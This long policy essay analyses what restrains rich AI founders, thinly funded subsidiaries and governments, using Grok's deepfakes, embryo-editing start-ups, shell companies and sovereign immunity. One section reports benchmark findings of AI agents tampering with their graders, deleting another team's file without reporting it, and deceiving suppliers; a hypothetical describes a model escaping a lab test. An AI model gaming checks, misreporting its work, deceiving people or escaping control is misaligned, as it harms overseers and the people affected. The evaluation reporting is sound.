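In July 2025 Grok posted messages on X praising Adolf Hitler, after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted the posts and apologised. Grok later posted Holocaust denial, which became part of a French criminal investigation. French police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026).

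In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

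This is close to the test that Trout's question cannot provide, because more safety staff would have been cheap. A hundred at $500,000 each would have cost $50 million a year, about 0.01% of Musk's 2025 fortune. X also did not look hard for the problem. European law requires the largest platforms to assess their services' risks every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

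Musk may have expected to make money from the controversy. French prosecutors suspect him of encouraging it to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Vergnolle thinks xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. If that is right, λ was not the problem, because Musk cared about money and judged that the publicity was worth more than any likely penalty. Governments could change that calculation by making penalties larger and quicker.

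Musk's quarrel with advertisers is just as hard to interpret. In November 2023, when large companies stopped advertising on X, he publicly and obscenely told them to keep their money. Nine months later, X sued some of them over the lost business.

xAI did change Grok under pressure, but not by much. In January 2026 it announced limits on explicit images of real people. Reuters journalists found the next month that Grok still produced them, even when they warned it that the person had not consented. That finding appears in InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), an article about Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI over sexualised fakes of herself. Her lawyers say xAI's own instructions told Grok that there were no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. In June, IBTimes UK's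 *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

Musk's companies have preferred to blame users. X warned in January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. In July xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing its safeguards, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Customers who made the images had little reason to complain, because they got what they asked for. Many of the victims had probably never used Grok, and concern for its reputation restrains a company least when the people it harms are not its customers.

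Regulators could threaten large penalties but were slow to impose them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months later, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case. The European Commission had not decided its own case by early December. Canada moved faster and found a violation of its privacy law, according to Weisberger's *Elon Musk’s legal problems have gone international, so naturally he’s doing politics* (2026).

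Ofcom had more success with a narrower demand. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X now responds faster. X apparently responds to a regulator that keeps asking for the same figures, though Ofcom is still worried about how well X removes the material.

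### Do other companies' models behave better?

If founder control were the main cause of Grok's problems, models from companies with ordinary shareholders should behave better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, allows a rough comparison. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, told to free up space in a file store shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

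Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8% of runs, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has many outside shareholders. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Google's owners did not change between the two models, so something else must explain the difference, such as training methods or model size.

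The companies differ less clearly on other tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI run simulated vending-machine businesses, and all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These results do not show that founder control makes models dishonest, though it may well have made the image scandal worse.

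### Editing embryos with private money

Biotechnology has an older example of people funding a dangerous project with their own or their backers' money. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators said that he had raised his own funds and organised his own team to avoid supervision.

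His university dismissed him, and the authorities barred him for life from work in reproductive medicine. China charged him with "illegal medical practices" and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The court also fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000. These penalties stopped his work on embryos for several years, but after his release in 2022 he announced a new laboratory in Beijing to develop gene therapies.

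Embryo editing is still dangerous. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they cannot be sure the rest are healthy before a pregnancy begins. If the edit goes wrong, the child may pass the mistake on to later generations. Lawsuits are a poor deterrent because the harm might not appear until long after the company has spent its money.

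Several American companies nevertheless took up the idea in 2025. The best funded is Preventive, which raised $30 million. Fortune (2025) names Brian Armstrong, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, Altman's husband, as investors. A reporter who investigated the company told the Californian broadcaster KQED that Altman's family office had backed it too. Executives privately said they had found a couple with a genetic disease interested in taking part, according to a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

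Money may not be the main attraction. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who cannot do this. An investor who cared only about profit would want a larger market, which some enthusiasts see in enhancements such as making babies taller or smarter. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, biotech founder Max Berry argued that enhancement was the only real use for the technology.

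Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States and many other countries. The American ban relies on a budget clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for such a trial. Congress has renewed the clause every year since 2015. Undark reports concern that start-ups will lobby Congress to drop it or go somewhere with looser laws. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the start-up Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates.

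So far the companies have struggled for more ordinary reasons. Manhattan Genomics planned to test its methods on monkeys before moving on to human embryos, but it closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, returned the investors' money, according to *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. She started another company, Origin Genomics, which was testing its technology on cells in New York in September (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Preventive was still pursuing embryo editing in May (Piquard 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

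The ban has probably made a difference, since these companies are doing laboratory research and talking about approval instead of going straight to patients. But they could avoid it by moving abroad. Preventive started in a rented office, and its co-founder Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to move. It can register a company abroad in a few days, but its computers are expensive and conspicuous. Trout estimates that xAI's supercomputer in Memphis would be worth about $27 billion with all the chips the company planned to buy. A very rich owner could still build or rent another abroad, though neighbours and governments would probably notice.

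### What still works on a rich owner?

An injunction should worry a rich developer more than damages, because the developer can pay damages and carry on, while an injunction forbids the conduct. Asato wants a British court to make xAI install effective and permanent safeguards against sexualised fakes of her. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) describes a lawsuit by an American abuse victim who accuses xAI of training its AI on images of her abuse, and says the suit could force xAI to destroy the model. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar remedy in 2021, when it made a photo app called Everalbum delete algorithms that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

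Losing Grok would hurt Musk no matter how much money he had left. But both lawsuits are recent, and both were filed after the harm had occurred. A court will rarely stop a developer from training a model because of what the model might do, so injunctions are much better at preventing a second accident than a first.

Criminal law can punish the founder personally, and although his company can pay his fine, it cannot serve his prison sentence. The French offence of sharing sexual deepfakes carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. To a man with $374 billion, that fine is like seven cents to somebody with $374,000, so only the prison term could deter him.

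France has not been able to make Musk attend an interview. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) says he ignored a summons in April 2026. In May, prosecutors asked judges to place him and his companies under formal investigation, a step well short of a conviction. If he stays away again, the judges can do this by issuing a warrant. Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, repeated the demand in a book, as Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

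He Jiankui went to prison because he lived in the country that prosecuted him. Musk lives in the United States, and the main consequence for him so far is that visiting France has become risky. Whether criminal law restrains a founder therefore depends on whether his own government is willing to prosecute him, and it may not be if he is a political ally or an important supplier.

Losing staff hurts small companies most. A quarrel between founders was enough to close Manhattan Genomics. At xAI, half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026, but the company carried on. Grok 4.7, released later that year, earned more than Anthropic's newest Opus model in Andon Labs' vending-machine test, a first for a Grok model. Staff can restrain a founder only if they disagree with him and he cannot replace them. OpenAI's employees were hard to replace in 2023, and they used that leverage to get their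 chief executive reinstated after the board fired him.

Public buyers had considerable leverage over xAI and used very little of it. In July 2025, about a week after Grok praised Hitler, the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, twice the annualised revenue that Trout reports for the end of 2024. The department could have made the money conditional on better testing or a larger safety team. In September the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agreed to supply them with Grok for 42 cents each. In January 2026, while regulators abroad were opening investigations into Grok's images, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. A founder who sees governments buy his product during one scandal has little reason to expect to lose their business over the next.

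## What restrains a shell company or a thinly funded subsidiary?

Limited liability protects a billionaire's other wealth from his laboratory's debts. It protects parent companies in the same way, so a large corporate group can put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with almost no assets.

### Moving the money out of reach

Suppose a technology group with $200 billion in reachable assets wants to train a hazardous model. It sets up a new company to train and run the model, and funds it with $50 million. One sister company owns the computers and rents them to the new company by the month, and another owns the software. The new company sells access to the model but pays nearly everything it earns to its sister companies in rent and licence fees. If the model causes $500 billion of harm and a court holds the new company liable, victims can take at most the $50 million. They may get less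 if the group lent that money and took the company's assets as security, because the group can then claim those assets first.

New York's highest court considered this kind of arrangement in 1966, in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. William Carlton held shares in ten companies, each of which owned two taxis and carried the $10,000 of accident insurance the state required. A man injured by one of the taxis argued that the ten companies were really one business. The court said it was legal to split up a fleet, and that Carlton would owe nothing personally unless he had ignored the companies and run the business as his own. It said the legislature should deal with the problem if the required insurance was too low.

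The injured man was asking the court to pierce the corporate veil, an exceptional step that makes owners pay a company's debts. Judges usually want evidence of dishonesty, and keeping a company poor is rarely enough. In Ontario, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they typically pierce the veil when the company was formed for an illegal, fraudulent or improper purpose, or when those in control expressly directed a wrongful act.

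Courts are cautious partly because investors rely on the rule. Creditors usually try to collect a subsidiary's debts from its parent, but people who had won a judgment against the oil company Chevron tried to collect it from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary. An Ontario court refused. Mondaq reports that the court held that the subsidiary was a separate legal person, and that ruling otherwise would expose every Ontario subsidiary to its parent's creditors and make the province less attractive to investors.

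Robert Thompson's 1991 study *Piercing the Corporate Veil* found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of some 1,600 American cases. They never did so against the shareholders of a publicly held company, and they did so less often in tort cases than in contract disputes. The odds for a typical claim are probably lower than 40%, since lawyers tend to bring the most promising cases.

Even a 40% chance of veil piercing would not justify the precaution for the group in the earlier example, where spending $1 billion lowers the risk of a $500 billion disaster by 0.8 percentage points. With $200 billion exposed, the group would save about $640 million in expected liability. The chance of veil piercing would have to exceed 62.5% before the precaution was worth buying.

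### Do companies really do this?

The economist Rausser, in a summary of a research project, describes two common ways large firms respond when the law makes hazardous industries liable for accidents. Some move the dangerous process into a subsidiary, and others buy what they need from an outside supplier instead. Either way, the company doing the dangerous work typically has too little money to survive an accident.

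*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether small corporations multiplied faster in riskier sectors after liability rules changed in the early 1970s. It studied industries where workers' exposure to dangerous substances can cause disease many years later, which gives a company plenty of time to move its money. Small corporations did multiply faster in the riskier sectors, and the paper estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. That is a remarkably large effect, and some of those companies may have had other reasons to enter dangerous trades.

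Evidence from pollution is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares toxic spills across American states, which introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. It finds that spills became rarer and less severe under strict liability, after accounting for the possibility that spills had influenced which states adopted it. Strict liability may also have led small firms to specialise in riskier processes, but it did not necessarily increase their number.

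Texas is a better test because it took away some of the protection that bankruptcy gave small oil and gas producers. A 2001 law made producers buy private cover, usually a bond, which is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if the company does not. Insurers set the price based on a driller's finances and safety record, according to an American Economic Association summary of the research. If small firms had been taking risks they could not pay for, they should have changed their behavior more than large ones when the law took effect.

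Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that they did. Small firms produced less, and their environmental records improved greatly. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some expensive production that may have done more harm than good stopped. An earlier version of the paper reported that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately, mostly small firms, often with poor environmental records. It also reported that, among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs.

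This is strong evidence that a financial requirement can restrain thinly funded companies. But Texas had larger producers that could afford to clean up an ordinary well. A similar rule for AI would move work to companies that could pay for more accidents, though few or none could pay for a $500 billion one.

### The laboratory in Reedley

A laboratory found in Reedley, California, shows how long someone can use companies to evade the courts. Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese businessman, had created dozens of companies in Canada, China, the Cayman Islands and elsewhere, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. One of them licensed cattle-breeding technology from an American firm, XY, then underpaid the royalties and gave XY false reports.

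XY sued, and in 2012 the Supreme Court of British Columbia awarded it $8.6 million against the company and three employees, according to a summary by the Supreme Court of Canada. The next year, according to vLex's *The Second Opinion*, an appeal court refused to pierce the veil between Zhu's companies, although it ordered a retrial of one claim against the wider group. In 2016 the British Columbia court ordered Zhu and others to pay C$330 million. It found that he had ignored the separation between his companies and appointed nominees, people who hold shares or office on someone else's behalf, to hide his control and shield himself from liability. Zhu did not come to court when summoned, and he left Canada with a warrant out for his arrest.

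In the United States, Zhu took the name David He and founded Universal Meditech. The committee found a receipt showing that the company paid an accountant $625 to set up a Nevada holding company. Companies from Zhu's old, supposedly defunct network lent Universal Meditech $240,000 in 17 instalments. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, he hired supermarket workers, phone salespeople and others who would not ask questions, and sold more than a million faulty COVID tests for nearly $4 million.

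A lawsuit did uncover the danger in 2022, when a customer sued Universal Meditech and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its building in Fresno. The inspection revealed pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu responded by moving the business to the nearby town of Reedley and renaming it Prestige Biotech. In December 2022 a local building inspector, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found about 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials. The FBI closed its first inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site.

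Officials disagree about how dangerous the laboratory was. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis. Prosecutors now say the agencies concluded that these materials came from a failed attempt to manufacture COVID tests and put nobody at risk. In 2023, the committee thought the risk was impossible to know because officials had tested too little. The laboratory may not have come close to causing a disaster, but its owner had given his neighbours no way to find out whether they were in danger.

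In 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, which covered fraud, selling misbranded medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the counts was for keeping pathogens in a warehouse. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported in October that he had asked for a new trial and that the court planned to sentence him on 14 December.

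Local government paid $350,000 to dispose of the laboratory's contents. The city used an old ordinance to try to recover the cost from the property, according to an article republished by the Office of Congressman Jim Costa. This was sensible because the warehouse would stay where it was even if Zhu renamed a company. The city and county also had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed materials until a court dismissed it.

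In early 2026, police and federal agents searched two houses in Las Vegas and found more of Zhu's materials. One house was owned by a company connected to Zhu, who had been in custody since 2023. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) says he was apparently able to keep a laboratory running from custody. Slides from the Nevada Office of Emergency Management describe only an attempt to open a laboratory with items from California, which somebody moved between addresses in late 2023. Investigators took 1,266 samples, and tests of the first 15 items detected influenza A and B. Many materials had decayed too badly to identify.

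Howell says these sites weren't found sooner because American oversight mostly covers federally funded research. About a quarter of the country's research on pathogens is private. Zhu's companies could buy pathogens from accredited suppliers without anyone checking what the pathogens were for.

### Spyware under sanctions

Intellexa, a group of companies that sells spyware called Predator, has faced more determined opponents. Predator can read everything on a phone and switch on its microphone and camera. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, lists Egypt's intelligence services and a Sudanese paramilitary group among the customers. One company in the group, Cytrox in North Macedonia, developed the spyware, and another processed payments. The US Treasury called one of the group's leaders, Sara Hamou, "a corporate off-shoring specialist."

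Suing such a group is difficult for several reasons. The victim may never learn that somebody infected their phone, let alone which government did it or which company sold the software. Sanctions avoid some of these difficulties because officials can impose them without an injured plaintiff or a company with money. The Commerce Department restricted Intellexa's access to American technology in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the founder, Tal Dilian, along with Hamou and five companies, as ICIJ reported. Six months later it added five more people and an offshore company. Treasury sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with it.

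Intellexa kept operating despite the sanctions. In December 2025, Vögele (2025), a researcher at the security company Recorded Future, still saw its spyware active in several countries, including Iraq, although the group had changed its infrastructure and methods. The Record reported that the research also linked companies in Kazakhstan and the Philippines to the group. The sanctions may still have reduced Intellexa's sales, but nobody outside the group knows by how much.

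The sanctions also seem to have disrupted business outside spyware, at least for a while. ICIJ (2025) found that the website of Medovie, a skincare business with ties to the group, went offline soon after the first Treasury sanctions. It came back in 2025 with a new Portuguese company behind it, whose owner is listed in the Portuguese register as a 26-year-old who had earlier appeared as the director of Cytrox.

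The Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people, including Hamou, at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025). The Record could not establish whether the three still worked for the group. Sanctions can reach individuals whom a court would struggle to connect with a company's debts, but they last only as long as a government wants them to.

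### Buying chips through a "realtor"

Shell companies have already helped buyers obtain AI chips they could not have bought openly. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice charged four people with breaking those rules through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. Despite its name, Janford had never taken part in a property deal. Prosecutors alleged that it was a front for buying Nvidia chips, and that the group sent 400 of them to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officials stopped two further shipments, including one of ten supercomputers. The four allegedly received $3.89 million from China.

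A Texas case announced the next month was much larger. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. More than $50 million of the money came from China. At around $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000, far fewer than a frontier developer would want. A buyer could use several such companies, but each would give investigators another chance to notice the smuggling.

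The threat of damages did not deter these companies, which existed to put an American name on the order and could close once the chips had left. Prosecutors instead charged the people involved and seized goods. By December 2025, authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider Texas investigation. Chips are harder to hide than money because somebody has to pack and ship them.

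### Making companies hold money

A legislature can address the problem by requiring a frontier developer to hold a minimum amount of its own money or to buy insurance. If the company with $50 million had to put $20 billion at risk, the precaution in the example would save it $160 million instead of $400,000. It would still refuse to spend $1 billion, but would now pay for any equally effective precaution that cost less than $160 million.

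A minimum-asset rule and compulsory insurance produce that saving in different ways. A company with $20 billion of its own at stake has a reason to be careful even if nobody monitors it. If it buys insurance instead, it gains from the precaution only if the insurer notices. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $200 million when the chance of disaster is 1%, and $40 million when the chance is 0.2%. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same premium, which is the weakness Shavell found in compulsory cover. But a minimum-asset rule shuts out a small, careful company that could afford the premium but could never raise $20 billion.

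A group could evade a minimum-asset rule by lending its subsidiary the money shortly before an inspection and taking it back afterwards. The rule therefore has to lock the money up or require a bank to guarantee it. Insurance has a similar weakness if a developer can use a captive, an insurer that it owns. A captive with $200 million can write a policy for $20 billion, but it could not pay victims' claims far beyond the $200 million. Trout would bar pure captives for developers that must insure against catastrophes.

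In Texas, a company can obey the law and still post a bond too small to cover plugging its wells. The Texas Observer explains that the amount depends on how many wells the company has. Under the state's standard schedule, an operator with 11 to 99 wells posts $50,000, and one with 100 or more posts $250,000. An operator with 198 wells can therefore post $150,000 less by dividing them equally between two companies. Even the larger bond comes to at most $2,500 a well, a fraction of the usual cost of plugging one, so taxpayers may have to pay the rest.

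Companies can also separate good assets from bad ones after posting a bond. ProPublica reports that Remnant, an oil company in New Mexico and Texas, filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving in the area, while its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Remnant left 401 wells in New Mexico, many of them idle. An AI developer could similarly sell its computers to a sister company once an accident looked likely. Courts can reverse some such transfers, but only if somebody finds them and pays for the lawsuit.

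### Reaching the people in control

Governments could make companies disclose their true owners. This would help victims and officials find the other companies in a group, and it would make chip sellers more suspicious of a property firm that ordered supercomputers. The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, before the Tampa and Texas cases became public, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

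A register also helps only if it names the real owners. The Canadian court found that Zhu's shareholders were owners "on paper," and Zhu later gave American officials a false name for himself. Checking who pays a company's bills and gives its staff orders would reveal more than checking who holds its shares, but it requires investigators and time.

Once officials know who was in charge, the law can hold that person or company liable for their own part in the harm, without piercing the veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company owes clean-up costs if it itself managed the pollution from its subsidiary's factory, but not simply because it owns and controls the subsidiary. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a parent whose executives decided how to test a subsidiary's model and when to release it.

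Under that rule, the parent would also know what to avoid. It could set the subsidiary's budget and deadline and leave safety decisions to the subsidiary's managers, who would know what their owner wanted. Executives could also hold jobs at both companies. Under *Bestfoods*, courts may presume that such people are acting for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its business, so victims would have to prove otherwise. A legislature could instead make every controlling owner liable for catastrophic harm, whatever part it played. This rule would be the hardest to evade, and it would end limited liability for controlling owners in the cases where they most want it.

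### Counting affiliates together

California already treats a corporate group as one developer for a narrower purpose. SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. The subsidiary with $50 million would therefore have the same duties as a large company if its group earned enough, and nobody would have to prove fraud.

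The test would have covered xAI if the law had existed at the end of 2024. xAI's own revenue was only about $100 million a year, but Elon Musk also controlled X, whose revenue was well over $500 million. The test decides which developers have extra duties, but it would not have made X pay for harm that xAI caused. A victim who wanted damages from an affiliate would still need another legal basis for claiming them.

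A group can try to escape the test by giving up formal control of the subsidiary. It might sell most of the shares to several friendly investors, none with a controlling stake, and keep its influence through loans and computing contracts. Officials could argue that such contracts amount to control, but they would first have to discover the contracts. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new developer with no large affiliates could train and release a model before its own revenue counted.

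Revenue is a poor measure of some developers. A retired founder with $100 billion in shares of companies he no longer controls could fund a laboratory that trains a frontier model but has no revenue. The version of New York's AI safety law that the legislature passed in 2025 avoided this problem by testing whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The state later switched to a revenue test like California's. A spending test also has a loophole, since a friendly owner could rent computers to the developer at a token price. Counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training would remove the incentive to disguise the price, provided officials could find out which computers did the work.

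## Can anyone sue a government over the AI it builds or commissions?

People harmed by a shell company can usually sue it but may find no money to collect. A government has plenty of money, but sovereign immunity often ends a case before a judge considers whether anyone was careless. Many governments have agreed in advance to certain kinds of lawsuit, so a victim's chances depend largely on where the harm happened and who employed the people responsible.

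Suppose an American national laboratory trains a model to find flaws in software. The model escapes during a test and shuts down computers at hospitals in Ohio and Germany, causing several deaths and $2 billion of damage.

### Suing the US government

The Ohio hospital's best chance is the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the federal government liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be. The hospital must first ask the agency for compensation, and can sue if the agency refuses or does not answer within six months. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages, so Weil's plan to charge developers extra for near misses would not work here. The Act does not allow strict liability either, so the hospital must prove that somebody at the laboratory was careless, and the government may withhold classified records that would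 show it.

The Act also excludes decisions that involve a judgement about policy. Courts ask whether a rule specified exactly what the employee had to do. If not, they ask whether it was the kind of choice that involves weighing public goals such as safety, cost and speed. The hospital would almost certainly lose if it argued that the laboratory should never have trained the model. It would probably also lose if it argued that security was too weak for such a dangerous project, since officials had to decide how much security was worth paying for. It would have a good case if a written rule required staff to disconnect the test computers from the internet and somebody forgot.

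The Supreme Court applied this test to a vaccine in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said officials had licensed it without receiving the safety data the rules required. The court let the family sue because officials had no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. The result is fair to the family, but it gives the government a reason to keep its rules vague. Strict written rules make a laboratory safer, but they also expose it to lawsuits that it could mostly avoid under a vague instruction to use good judgement.

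A government can remain immune from lawsuits even after a very large accident. In 1947 more than 500 people died in Texas City when two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The fertiliser came from a federal programme to help feed countries recovering from the war. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that decisions about how to make, bag and ship it were matters of discretion, for which the government could not be sued. The victims got nothing from the courts, but Congress later passed a special law to compensate them.

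Service members have even fewer rights, because under *Feres v. United States* (1950) they cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. If the escaped model also disabled a military hospital, a soldier's civilian wife could sue over her injuries, but a soldier hurt in the same failure probably could not. Since 2019 Congress has let service members claim compensation from the Defense Department for medical malpractice in military hospitals, but a computer failure caused by another agency's model might not count.

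Even a successful lawsuit might not deter the laboratory much. The Treasury pays most judgments against the government from a permanent fund, so the money usually does not come out of the agency's budget. Victims also cannot normally sue federal employees personally for carelessness at work.

The German hospital is worse off, because the Act excludes harm suffered in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion applies even if someone in the United States made the mistake. A German court would probably also dismiss the case, because it would regard the laboratory's research as a sovereign act. The United States might still pay to avoid a quarrel with an ally. In 1955 it gave Japan $2 million, without admitting liability, after fallout from a nuclear test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

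### How a private company can acquire protection

Federal employees run only one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Companies and universities run the others under contract, and the Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors' mistakes. If a contractor ran the laboratory in the example, the Ohio hospital would sue the contractor under state law, as it would any other business.

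The contractor might then rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of but the government did not.

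This defence would not protect an AI company that sold the Pentagon its ordinary chatbot, because the government would not have specified the design. The company would have a much better argument if the Pentagon ordered a version without certain safeguards for planning cyberattacks and approved the changes in detail. Courts disagree about how far *Boyle* extends beyond military equipment, so the defence is less certain to cover a contract with a civilian agency.

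The third condition removes one reason for a company to hide what it knows. But the company has to report only the dangers it has found, and it gains nothing from looking for more. Ramakrishnan's worry about developers avoiding research into their own models therefore applies here too.

A contractor that disobeys its instructions has less protection from lawsuits. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let a wounded soldier, Winston Hencely, continue his negligence suit against the military contractor Fluor. An Afghan employee of Fluor had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base, killing five people and wounding 17, and the Army's investigation held Fluor primarily responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the court held that state law is overridden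 only where the contractor's conduct can be considered the government's own.

*Hencely* would help the Ohio hospital if the contractor had ignored an order to keep the model offline, but not if officials had ordered the contractor to connect it to the internet. The two sides would argue about who decided what, and the evidence might be secret. The three dissenting judges warned that Fluor would probably blame the military, and that a court would then have to examine how commanders weighed the risk and could demand sensitive documents. A trial over a secret AI project would be at least as difficult.

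Congress could also protect contractors by statute. It has already done so for atomic weapons testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under that law, people harmed by a contractor's negligence must sue the United States instead, and the government can then defend itself by claiming that its decisions about the tests were discretionary. If Congress copied this arrangement for military AI, some victims would have nobody to sue.

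Under a federal indemnity, the victim can still sue the contractor and win, but the government pays some or all of the bill. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets agencies promise indemnity to contractors that take on unusually hazardous work for national defence. The Department of Energy also generally reimburses the companies that run its laboratories for claims their insurance does not cover, unless their managers acted in bad faith.

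Indemnities help victims but weaken deterrence. In the running example, the $1 billion precaution reduces expected damages for a firm with $20 billion by about $160 million. If the government agreed to pay all damages above the first $500 million, the precaution would save the firm only $4 million. The government would then have to require the precaution in the contract, because the firm would have almost no financial reason to take it.

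The SAFETY Act of 2002 also lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products. If an approved product fails in a terrorist attack, the law limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department required it to buy. An AI company could apply for this protection for a model that screens orders for dangerous pathogens. It would still face ordinary lawsuits over its other products, just as a company that built a model for the Pentagon would over its commercial work.

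### Suing a foreign government

If a foreign government's laboratory had trained the model, the Ohio hospital would face the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which makes foreign states immune in American courts unless an exception applies. One exception covers wrongful acts that cause injury or property damage in the United States, but courts have interpreted it narrowly.

The leading case on hacking is *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017). An American citizen living in Maryland, who used the name Kidane in court, opened an email attachment that infected his computer with FinSpy spyware. The spyware recorded his internet calls for months and sent information to a server in Ethiopia. A federal appeals court refused to hear his case against the Ethiopian government. It said it could hear the case only if the entire wrong had taken place in the United States, and the planning of the attack and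 preparation of the spyware had happened abroad.

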